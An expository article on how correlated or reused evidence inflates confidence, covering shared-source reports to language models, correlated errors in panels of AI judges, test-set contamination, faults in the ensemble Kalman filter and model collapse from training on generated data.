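Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A report with a likelihood ratio of 4 turns even odds into odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Five such reports, if independent, would give odds of 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. If the five are copies of a single report, the correct probability is still 80%, and counting the report five times would put the chance of error at about one in a thousand instead of one in five.

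Reports that share a source often aren't exact copies, so the later ones may add some information. Suppose a source is right 80% of the time, and five analysts each read it and report its conclusion correctly 90% of the time, making their mistakes independently. One analyst's report is then right 74% of the time. If two agree, the probability rises to 79%, and if all five agree, it rises to 80%. The extra reports reduce the risk of relying on a misreading, but not the risk that the source is wrong. Treating the five matching reports as independent would give a probability of 99.5%.

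The prior can also contain the same evidence. A language model that learned a false claim from a web page, and later retrieves that page, may treat it as confirmation. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied a related problem in more than ten million trials with twelve models. Their example is a faulty calculator that gives 4 × 28 + 15 as 137 instead of 127. The models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had already considered it probable, so outside errors that matched a model's own did more damage than random errors at the same rate. The damage came from this overlap, not from giving prior opinions too much weight. In the arithmetic tests, the models gave their prior opinions only 0.20 to 0.65 of the weight that Bayes' rule requires.

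### One memo and thirty-two reports

In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) measured the effect of repeated reports from one source. The title refers to Sybil attacks, in which one participant poses as many. Bara uses the term for reports that seem to add support for a conclusion but contain no new information about it.

The experiment used a small language model and memos about the revenue of fictional companies.

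1. Bara drew each company's true revenue at random, with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The figures in the memo added up to a total that typically differed from the truth by 50.
2. The memo did not state this total. It gave the revenue of one business segment, the revenue of another as a percentage of the first, and the revenue of a third as growth over the previous quarter. The model had to work out the total, and sometimes made mistakes.
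3. The model produced up to 32 separate estimates from the same memo. Bara combined them into a 95% range for the true revenue, and repeated this for 300 companies.

Three methods of combining the reports gave very different coverage.

| What the method assumes | Coverage of the 95% ranges, from 1 to 32 reports |
|---|---|
| All reports are independent | Falls from 94.0% to 26.3% |
| The reports share a memo but have independent reading errors | Between 85.0% and 94.0% |
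| The reports share a memo and have correlated reading errors | Between 94.0% and 95.3% |

With 32 reports, the typical error was about 5.5 times what the independent method stated. Allowing for the shared memo removed most of the overconfidence. The rest came mainly from the model, which tended to misread a given memo in the same way each time. If σ² is the variance of the memo's error, ν² the variance of the reading errors and γ the correlation between them, the average of n reports has an error variance of

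σ² + γν² + (1 − γ)ν²/n

Only the last term shrinks as n grows. Using data from 100 other companies, Bara estimated that σ² was about 2,519, ν² about 5,108 and γ about 0.72. By these estimates, the memo's error made up 33% of the variance of a single report, and repeated misreadings another 48%. The correlation between two reports was therefore about 0.81, and 32 reports were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Allowing only for the shared memo would have given 2.8.

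As a control, Bara kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of separate memos they were based on. With one memo, the method that treated the reports as independent had 40.0% coverage, against 86.0% for the method that allowed for a shared memo. With 16 memos, both had 92.7% coverage, so the number of reports did no harm by itself.

Bara decided to test correlated reading errors only after the simpler correction had fallen short, although the estimate of γ came from separate data. The correlation of 0.81 is specific to one small model doing arithmetic that was difficult for it. A model that read the memos perfectly would have no reading errors to repeat, but its reports would be exact copies, with a correlation of 1.

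### Why the text of reports cannot settle whether they share a source

A system that combines reports might try to detect copies by comparing their text. Bara proves that no method based on the reports alone can always work. Suppose a claim has even odds and two reports, each right 70% of the time, both support it. If one report is a copy of the other, the probability of the claim is 70%. If they are independent, it is

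0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84.5%

The reports are identical in both cases, so any fixed rule must give the same answer in both. The best compromise is about 77%, which is wrong by 7 percentage points either way. Knowing how accurate each report is doesn't help, because the rule in the example already includes that information.

Reports with a common source may still often resemble each other, so similarity could help identify them. Bara tested a method that groups reports with similar explanations and counts each group once. For 200 companies, Bara varied the wording of the explanations and the number of memos behind four reports. Changing the wording changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while going from one memo to four changed it by 0.04. When all four reports were based on one memo, the method's coverage was 12.5 percentage points lower with varied wording than with similar wording.

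This test was deliberately hard. The explanations came from fixed templates unconnected to the model's own reasoning, so they could contain no trace of a common source. Real reports may contain one, such as a shared misprint, odd phrase or citation. The experiment shows that similarity can mislead, but not how often it does in practice.

The scores from a panel of judges have the same limitation. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), an error shared by all the judges does not change how much they disagree, so identifying it from their scores requires an outside reference or further assumptions. The judges can agree closely even when their scores contain a large error.

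Systems can avoid part of this problem by recording where each report came from. But these records may be false or incomplete, and two sources with no recorded connection may still share a hidden cause of error. Statisticians also have cautious methods for combining estimates whose correlation is unknown.

### The nine-judge study

When developers have language models grade other models' work, they sometimes use a panel of models from different companies in the hope that the judges' mistakes will cancel out. If the judges were independent, agreement would be very strong evidence. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the probability that a unanimous panel of K independent advisers is right on a yes-or-no question:

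1 / (1 + (q/p)^K)

where p is the chance that each adviser is right and q = 1 − p. For nine advisers who are each right 70% of the time, it is 99.95%. But a unanimous panel looks the same to the user whether all its members are right or all are wrong, and correlated errors make the second case more common.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli used 1,000 sentence pairs that 100 people had already labelled, and counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority label.

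The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The effective number of judges was therefore

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the pairs, and on those they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous cases, not 9.1%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independence would have predicted fewer than one.

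The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. On two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Identifying the best judge requires labelled cases, so these comparisons don't show that a randomly chosen judge would do as well as a panel.

The effective number stayed between 1.9 and 2.5 across all the datasets, prompts and settings that Kohli tried. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it slightly, from 2.18 to 1.94. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, since the average correlation was about 0.39 for pairs from different companies and 0.44 for pairs from the same company.

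The study's labels are a weakness because many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a judge that agreed with 45 of the 100 people could still count as wrong. But when Kohli kept only the 179 pairs on which at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still just 2.67.

A larger panel does not solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on the same three kinds of task and found an effective number of 2.0 to 2.2 by Kohli's measure. The panel reproduced the full distribution of human answers as accurately as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. A third measure, based on how varied the judges' errors were, gave 4.2 to 6.5. The effective number therefore depends on its purpose, and a panel with more varied errors doesn't necessarily have a more accurate average.

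### Shared difficulty and shared errors

Correlated errors are common among language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Kohli's judges are older than the best models of late 2026, but this trend gives no reason to expect newer judges to be more independent.

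Models that answer wrongly can be expected to agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Comparing the models' arguments instead of counting votes can help identify correct minority answers. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model examine the point where the agents' reasoning diverged, which raised accuracy by an average of about 3 percentage points over majority voting.

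Models can also fail together because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of a set of yes-or-no questions are easy and half are hard, and every model has a 95% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 45% chance on each hard one. The models answer independently, and each is right on 70% of the questions overall. Across the whole set, their errors have a correlation of 0.25²/(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.30. A majority vote of nine models is right on 69% of the questions, no better than one model. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that, for repeated answers from one model, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the correct answer is the most common one, which is 50% in this example.

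Researchers disagree about how much of the measured correlation reflects shared errors. In Kohli's study, differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, or 13.5% with a finer division of the questions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reached a different result with data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. They fitted a statistical model in which the chance of a right answer depends on the language model's ability and the question's difficulty. Once they allowed for difficulty, much of the correlation on one leaderboard disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

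The two studies measured difficulty differently. Kohli used disagreement among people, which can miss questions that are easy for people but hard for models. Jo and colleagues inferred difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has learned the same falsehood, their method will classify the question as hard and find no shared error. They demonstrated this weakness by analysing only OpenAI's models. The correlation almost vanished, then reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can explain any pattern of agreement without shared error. On the leaderboard with the wider variety of models, some correlation remained, and the models formed clusters that matched their developers and families better than their strengths in particular subjects.

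Difficulty and shared error are easier to tell apart when answers are numerical, because the errors have a direction. A hard question should make errors larger, but if the models are independent and have no common bias, some will guess too high and others too low. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that call for a rough estimate. They measured errors in powers of ten and split each error into the model's average error on that question and the individual answer's deviation from that average.

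Repeated answers were independent in the sense that their deviations were almost uncorrelated, but those deviations were small. For a typical model, the average error on each question accounted for 90.6% of the variance, which makes 30 answers worth about 1.1 answers with independent errors. Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical model's error by 1.7%. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

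Different models also tended to miss in the same direction on the same question. All of them overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but the correlation between their average errors was still 0.60 to 0.69 after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this tendency. The remaining correlation could come from models learning from similar text, from misleading questions or from mistakes in the answer key, but difficulty alone would not produce it. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answers in the key, too few to explain most of the correlation.

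These results show that agreement among repeated answers is a very poor guide to confidence. If errors followed a normal distribution, a 90% range calculated from the spread of 30 answers would contain the true value only about 8% of the time. Debate made agreement even more misleading. After two rounds of agents seeing one another's answers and revising their own, the spread within a team had fallen by 93%, but the shared error had hardly changed.

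### How the correlation varies

The correlation depends heavily on the task and the models, so a figure from one study does not carry over to another system. The highest correlation cited here comes from *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which compared share-trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The models' majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, whereas the majority vote of three equally accurate but independent models would have been right 64.9% of the time.

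| Task | Study | Estimates combined | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging pairs of sentences | Kohli | 9, different models | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Choosing the better of two answers | Kohli | 9, different models | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Rough numerical estimates | Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30, different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Rough numerical estimates | Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30, same model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
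| Estimating revenue from one memo | Bara | 32, same model | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| Trading calls on shares | *Unanimously Bullish* | 3, different models | 0.96 | 1.03 |

Weather models share errors as well, though their correlations depend on the variable, the region and the lead time.

Using a less correlated model is not always the best way to reduce shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates of p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

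p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal state. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula shows why improving accuracy can reduce shared errors more than lowering the correlation does. If two models each accept 10% of false claims, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving one model's error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 2.9%.

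## Data used more than once

As the Belgian wind-power forecasts showed, prediction ranges based on a model's errors on its own training data are too narrow. Reuse is harder to notice when the test data are near-copies of the training data, when a weather centre uses one ensemble for two purposes, or when a model learns from an earlier model's output.

### How far training error understates real error

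Statisticians call the gap between the error on new outcomes and the error on the training data "optimism", a term that *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) traces to Bradley Efron's work of 1986. Let yᵢ be an outcome in the training data, ŷᵢ the fitted value, and yᵢ* a new outcome at the same input. The old and new outcomes have the same distribution, so their squares cancel on average, which leaves

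E[(yᵢ* − ŷᵢ)²] − E[(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²] = 2E[yᵢŷᵢ] − 2E[yᵢ*ŷᵢ] = 2 Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

The last step holds because the new outcome played no part in the fit and so is independent of ŷᵢ. Averaging over n cases gives

optimism = (2/n) Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

The more each outcome influences its own fitted value, the more the training error understates the model's prediction error. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) points out that this result needs no assumptions about the fitting method.

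In linear regression, each fitted value is a weighted sum of all the outcomes. If hᵢᵢ is the weight of yᵢ in its own fitted value ŷᵢ, and the outcomes have independent noise with variance σ², then Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) = hᵢᵢσ². With p coefficients and n outcomes, the weights hᵢᵢ add up to p, so the optimism is 2σ²p/n. When the linear equation has the right form, the expected mean squared error is σ²(1 − p/n) on the training data and σ²(1 + p/n) on new outcomes. Half of the optimism arises because fitting the noise lowers the training error, and the other half arises because it raises the error on new outcomes.

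New cases usually have new inputs too, which increases the error further. For normally distributed inputs, *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) gives an error of σ²(n − 1)/(n − p − 1). The table applies these results to 100 cases with a noise variance of 1.

| Coefficients | Training error | Error at the same inputs | Error at new inputs | Coverage of a 90% range set from training error |
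|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 88% |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 81% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.02 | 59% |

In simulations by Rosset and Tibshirani, the error at new inputs was considerably larger than the formula predicts when inputs took extreme values more often than they would under a normal distribution.

Standard regression software avoids most of this problem by dividing the sum of squared errors by n − p instead of n, and by widening its prediction ranges to allow for uncertain coefficients. More flexible models have no simple count of coefficients to subtract. A model that reproduces its training data exactly has a training error of zero and an optimism of 2σ², however well it predicts new cases. Patil and colleagues fitted linear models with 1 to 300 inputs to 100 cases, and the model that predicted best had more inputs than cases. Much worse models also had a training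 error of zero, so other data were needed to tell them apart.

Leaving out each case in turn, refitting the model and predicting the missing case gives an almost unbiased estimate of the error on new cases. Least squares requires no refitting, because the error on a left-out case equals its training error divided by 1 − hᵢᵢ, where hᵢᵢ is the case's leverage. With 20 coefficients and 100 cases, the average leverage is 0.2, so the error on a left-out case is typically a quarter larger than its training error.

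### Calibrating and correcting with the training data

The same problem affects corrections to a model's confidence. Suppose a classifier is right on 99.9% of its training cases with an average confidence of 99%, and on 92% of new cases with an average confidence of 98%. A developer who fits temperature scaling to the training cases will find the model slightly underconfident and raise its confidence, even though it is already overconfident on new cases. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that developers fit the temperature on a held-out set instead.

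Holding data out leaves fewer cases for each task. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) analyses a method that sorts predictions into equally filled groups and replaces the confidence in each group with the observed frequency. Reusing the training data adds a bias from overfitting, but the larger sample can reduce the other errors in the correction. With ten groups, the observed frequency in a group that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points if there are 500 held-out cases, and 0.6 points if there are 50,000 training cases. Reuse could therefore help a model that barely overfits, but the classifier above is about 8 points more accurate on its training data than on new cases, and that gap is larger than the held-out sampling error.

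Prediction-powered inference fails in the same way if the model was trained on the labelled cases that supply the correction. Song and colleagues tested this on their house-price data in 200 runs, each using 1,000 labelled homes for the correction. They trained the model either on other homes only or on those other homes plus the 1,000. The table shows how often the 90% ranges from PPI++ contained the true effects of income and night-time light on house prices.

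| Other homes in the training data | Income, labels reused | Night light, labels reused | Income, labels held out | Night light, labels held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 | 91.5% | 92.0% | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| 4,600 | 83.0% | 70.0% | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| 1,000 | 51.0% | 54.0% | 89.0% | 88.5% |

The problem was worse when more of the training set came from the reused homes. They made up about 4% of it in the first row and half in the last. In the last row, the ranges for income were about a third as wide as with held-out labels. Coverage fell much less for the effect of road length and was still 88% in the last row.

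Researchers without a separate training set can use cross-fitting. They divide the labelled cases into, say, five parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other four. No model then predicts cases it was trained on, but this does not guarantee narrower ranges. In tests by Song and colleagues, cross-fitted predictions from three inputs gave ranges about as wide as those from the labels alone, and sometimes wider. Adding an input that predicted prices well made the ranges much narrower. Every step that learns from the data, including the choice of inputs and settings, must use only the training parts, or information from the held-out part will leak into the model.

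### Test data that resemble the training data

Separate training and test sets can still share information. Daily temperatures are an example. Suppose the departures from the seasonal normal have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.7 from one day to the next, as in the earlier example of effective sample size. A researcher assigns days to the training and test sets at random, so most test days have a training day on either side. A flexible model that receives the date as an input can learn to interpolate between them. The smallest possible error variance is then

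(1 − 0.7²)/(1 + 0.7²) = 0.34

which is a typical error of 0.58. Nobody knows tomorrow's temperature when forecasting today's, however. A forecast from yesterday alone has a typical error of 0.71, and a forecast for a day next month has one of about 1.0. A 90% range set from the random test would cover 82% of outcomes a day ahead and 66% a month ahead.

A blocked split reduces this leakage by keeping whole periods or regions together, ideally with a gap between the training and test blocks. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton and colleagues (2020) compared random and blocked splits for predicting forest biomass in central Africa, using an inventory of 11.8 million trees. Their model appeared to predict more than half of the variation in biomass when they split the data at random, but almost none when they kept test areas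 away from training areas. The random test had mostly measured how well the model filled in values between nearby forest plots.

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that blocking underestimates accuracy when the goal is to map a region that already contains many measurements. Testing the map at a random sample of places in the region measures its accuracy directly. Test cases should therefore be as far from the known data as the new cases users will face. For a weather forecast, this means testing on dates later than those in the known data.

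In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Barz and Denzler (2020) found that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs, had a near-duplicate in the training set. Such duplicates can inflate a model's measured accuracy. If a model has memorised the answers to 20% of the test questions and gets 70% of the rest right, its measured accuracy is 76%. A developer who adjusts its average confidence to 76% will make it overconfident on new questions, where its accuracy would be about 70%.

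This problem is larger for language models because they learn from web text, which may include published test questions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues (2024) had people write new problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8k, a public test. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k questions word for word tended to have larger drops. The best models of the time showed little or no drop, so prior exposure to the test questions does not explain all high scores.

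*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) examined a programming test based on real bug reports. Models had to name the faulty file from the report alone. The best accuracy was 76% on projects in the test and 53% on projects outside it. Bug reports often contain clues to the file name, which would explain some correct guesses, but the higher accuracy on the test projects suggests that the models had memorised something about them. This could be general familiarity with popular software rather than memory of the particular bugs. Both studies show that scores can be too high, but neither measured how far the models' stated confidence was off.

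### The ensemble Kalman filter

Weather forecasters can reuse data when they estimate the current state of the atmosphere. The ensemble Kalman filter, which Geir Evensen introduced in 1994, starts with an ensemble of short-range forecasts and moves each member towards the new observations. The spread of the adjusted ensemble should show how uncertain the estimate is.

For a single quantity, such as the temperature at one station, the update has three steps.

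1. Calculate the variance P of the forecast members. The observation has a known error variance R.
2. Calculate the weight of the observation, K = P/(P + R). An uncertain forecast gives the observation more weight.
3. Move each member the fraction K of the way to the observation.

The mean of the updated members is the new best estimate. If P is the true variance of the forecast's error, the error variance of this estimate is

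(1 − K)²P + K²R = (1 − K)P

With P = R = 1, the weight K is 0.5 and the correct variance is 0.5. The forecast's error contributes (1 − K)²P = 0.25 and the observation's error contributes K²R = 0.25.

Early versions of the filter moved every member towards the same observed value. This halves each member's distance from the ensemble mean, which reduces the variance from 1 to 0.25. All the members share the observation's error, so it does not appear in their spread. The mean is still correct, but a 90% range based on the spread contains the truth only about 76% of the time. In *Analysis Scheme in the Ensemble Kalman Filter*, Burgers, van Leeuwen and Evensen (1998) showed that giving each member its own copy of the observation, with random noise of variance R added, restores the missing 0.25 of variance.

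This fault went unnoticed partly because Evensen's original test used very accurate observations. With a forecast variance of 1 and an observation variance of 0.02, the correct updated variance is 0.0196, but the faulty filter gives 0.00038. The filter's variance is about fifty times too small, but Burgers and colleagues note that the difference was less than 2% of the forecast variance, small enough to be mistaken for sampling noise. Atmospheric observations have larger errors relative to the forecast, so the fault matters more there.

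### Inbreeding

In 1998 Houtekamer and Mitchell described a separate fault, which they called inbreeding, that adding noise to the observations does not remove. The filter estimates P from the ensemble, uses it to calculate the weight, and then applies the weight to the same ensemble. A chance error in the estimate of P therefore affects both the weight and the spread that is supposed to show how well the weight worked.

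Suppose the true forecast variance is 1, but a small ensemble estimates it as 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, so the estimate is right on average. The table shows what happens when R = 1.

| Estimated forecast variance | Weight on the observation | Stated variance after the update | Actual error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Average | – | 0.47 | 0.54 |

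The stated variance falls below 0.5 on average because an underestimate lowers it more than an equal overestimate raises it. The actual error rises above 0.5 because both weights are wrong. *Ensemble Data Assimilation without Perturbed Observations* (Whitaker and Hamill, 2002) measured the first effect by repeating a single update one million times with random five-member ensembles. The average stated variance was about 0.44 both with and without noise added to the observations, which shows that the two faults are separate.

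In a small ensemble, the added noise never has exactly the right variance and can correlate with the members by chance. In the same experiment, it raised the typical error in the stated variance from 0.14 to 0.24, and 13 members with noise were only as accurate as five without it. Whitaker and Hamill therefore proposed leaving the observation unchanged and updating the members' deviations from the mean with a smaller weight. For P = R = 1, the mean moves with a weight of 0.5 and the deviations shrink by 29% instead of half, which leaves a variance of exactly 0.5. This corrects the first fault without adding noise, but it doesn't prevent inbreeding.

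Houtekamer and Mitchell proposed running two ensembles, each supplying the weight for the other. The error in the weight is then independent of the spread it is applied to. In the example above, this would give an average stated variance of 0.54, equal to the actual error. Whitaker and Hamill found the same pattern in their experiment. The stated variance was above the value for an infinite ensemble but very close to the actual error of the mean.

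### How a filter comes to ignore observations

Each forecast starts from the previous update, so if the spread is too small after one update, it is also too small in the next forecast, and the filter gives the next observation too little weight. The following table shows this for a filter that gives every member the same observation. The first forecast has the correct variance of 1, and both the stated and the actual variance double between updates as forecast errors grow.

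| Update | Weight on the observation | Stated variance after the update | Actual error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 1.21 |

A correct filter would keep a weight of 0.50 and a variance of 0.50 throughout. By the tenth update, the faulty filter is less accurate than the latest observation alone, which has an error variance of 1. The right weight would now be 0.69, but the stated variance has hardly changed, so it doesn't show the loss of accuracy. The weight settles at the value where each update removes only as much of the old error as the next forecast adds back. Old errors therefore persist, and every new observation adds more.

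In this example the weight stops falling at 0.29. Sampling error can push it lower, as Pasmans describes in *The Ensemble Kalman filter*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Reading. A small ensemble underestimates the spread of the forecast, the update reduces the spread further, and the next forecast starts from that smaller spread. After enough cycles there is no spread left and the filter can no longer use the observations, which meteorologists call filter divergence. For example, if R = 1 and the stated forecast variance has fallen to 0.01, the weight is about 1%, so an observation 10 degrees from the forecast moves the forecast by only a tenth of a degree.

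A real filter updates millions of variables, and chance correlations between them make their stated variance shrink faster. In a ten-member ensemble, two unrelated quantities have an average squared correlation of 1/9. If the observation and the forecast are equally uncertain, an irrelevant observation removes about 5.6% of a variable's stated variance. Ten such observations would remove about 44%, although they contain no information about the variable.

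In a shorter conference paper of the same title, Whitaker and Hamill tested a ten-member ensemble on a simplified atmosphere with 40 variables, over 50,000 updates. They suppressed correlations between distant points and widened the ensemble slightly before every update, a remedy called covariance inflation. The filter diverged when the widening was too small, whether or not it added noise to the observations. The best typical error was 0.21 with added noise and 0.16 without it, compared with an observation error of 1, so a filter that avoids divergence can be far more accurate than the observations it uses.

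### Models trained on model output

A model trained on another model's output can lose variety in much the same way. Take a normal distribution with a variance of 1, draw 100 values from it and fit a new normal distribution to them. Then draw 100 values from the fitted distribution, fit again, and so on. The usual fit measures the variance around the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the values than the true mean does. On average it recovers only 99% of the variance, because

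E[σ̂²] = (1 − 1/n)σ²

After 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. A few runs keep a high variance and raise this average, so a typical run ends lower, with a median of about 13%. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 would correct the bias and keep the average at 100%, but the median would still fall to about 36%.

The mean also drifts, because each round adds a sampling error that is undetectable in later rounds. After 100 rounds, the fitted mean is typically 0.8 original standard deviations from the true mean. With an error of that size and a variance 37% of the original, the fitted distribution's 90% range contains only 54% of the original population.

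Real data can stop the decline, but the result depends on how they are added. The table shows the expected variance after 100 rounds under four schemes.

| Data used in each round | Expected variance |
|---|---|
| 100 values from the previous fit | 37% |
| 90 values from the previous fit and the same 10 real values every time | 86% |
| 90 values from the previous fit and 10 new real values | 95% |
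| All real and generated values so far, with 100 generated values added each round | 98% |

Even one real value in ten preserves most of the variance, because the real values pull each new fit back towards the original distribution. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found a similar effect in a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned each generation of the model on text from the previous one. Performance got worse over the generations, but only slightly when they kept 10% of the original data in each round.

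In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained successive models on data generated by earlier ones, either replacing the old data or adding to it. For language models and models that generate images and molecules, replacing the old data made each generation worse, while keeping it prevented this collapse. For linear regression, they proved that if the old data is kept, the error stays below a fixed limit however many rounds follow.

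Keeping the old data prevents collapse but doesn't make the generated data informative. In the last row of the table, the collection grows to 10,000 values, but its mean is less accurate than the mean of the first 100 real ones. Its typical error is 0.13, whereas a researcher who treated all 10,000 as real and independent would state 0.01. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows a related limit for regression models trained on a mixture of real and generated data. If even a small fixed share of the data is generated and of lower quality, enlarging the dataset eventually stops reducing the error. This is compatible with old data preventing collapse, because an error can stay below a limit and still never approach the level that real data would allow.

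Repeatedly training a language model on its own output can distort both its overall level of confidence and how well that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) measured the two separately and found that they changed independently. Filtering or weighting the generated data by confidence improved one and harmed the other. Focal loss, a training objective that gives less weight to examples the model already finds easy, overcorrected the level of confidence. After a further correction with a single temperature per round, chosen without labelled answers, the model trained with focal loss had an AUROC, a measure of ranking, of 0.750, against 0.699 for standard training. The temperature correction can repair the level of confidence but cannot restore knowledge that the model has lost.

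## Why weather ensembles are often too narrow

Repeated updates can reduce an ensemble's spread before the forecast begins. Even an ensemble that starts with the right spread often becomes too narrow later, because its members don't represent every kind of error in the forecast.

### How large the spread should be

An ensemble is reliable if the actual outcome behaves like one more member, so that nobody could pick it out from among the members' forecasts more often than by chance.

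This condition determines how large the spread should be. Suppose that the M members and the outcome y are independent draws from the same distribution, with mean μ and variance σ². The outcome differs from μ with variance σ². The ensemble mean x̄ also differs from μ, with variance σ²/M, because it averages a limited number of members. The two differences are independent, so

E[(y − x̄)²] = σ² + σ²/M = σ²(1 + 1/M)

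The ensemble variance, calculated with M − 1 in the denominator, equals σ² on average. Over many forecasts, the mean squared error of the ensemble mean should therefore equal the average ensemble variance times (1 + 1/M). The factor is 1.02 for 50 members, so the typical error should be about 1% larger than the spread. For ten members, it should be about 5% larger.

Forecasters summarize the comparison with the spread-skill ratio. In the version that Asch and colleagues use, V is the average ensemble variance and MSE is the mean squared error of the ensemble mean:

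SSR = √[V / (MSE − V/M)]

The ratio of spread to error is 1 for a reliable ensemble and below 1 for an underdispersive one. A consistent warm or cold bias also lowers the ratio, because it adds to the error but not to the spread.

The same condition implies that the outcome is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places in the ranking from lowest to highest. Only the lowest and highest places are outside the ensemble, so with 50 members the outcome should fall outside 2/51 of the time, or about 4%. The table shows what happens if the spread is too small, assuming normal distributions with the correct centre.

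| Spread compared with the correct spread | Outcomes outside all 50 members | Coverage of a 90% range based on the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4% | 90% |
| 80% | 9% | 81% |
| 50% | 27% | 59% |

Adding members from the same narrow distribution widens the ensemble's range but doesn't correct its probabilities. With 540 members and half the correct spread, about 13% of outcomes would still fall outside that range, compared with 0.4% for a reliable ensemble of the same size.

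A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee reliability either. Suppose calm and unsettled days are equally common, and the correct spread is 1 °C on calm days and 3 °C on unsettled days. An ensemble with a spread of 2.24 °C every day has the right average variance, so its ratio is 1. Its 90% ranges contain the temperature on almost every calm day but on only 78% of unsettled days.

### Starting states and model errors

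An ensemble can be too narrow because its starting states are too similar. Suppose small forecast errors double every two days, and the differences between the members' starting states are half as large as the real error in the analysis. Both will grow at the same rate, so the spread will stay half as large as the error until the errors approach the natural variability of the weather.

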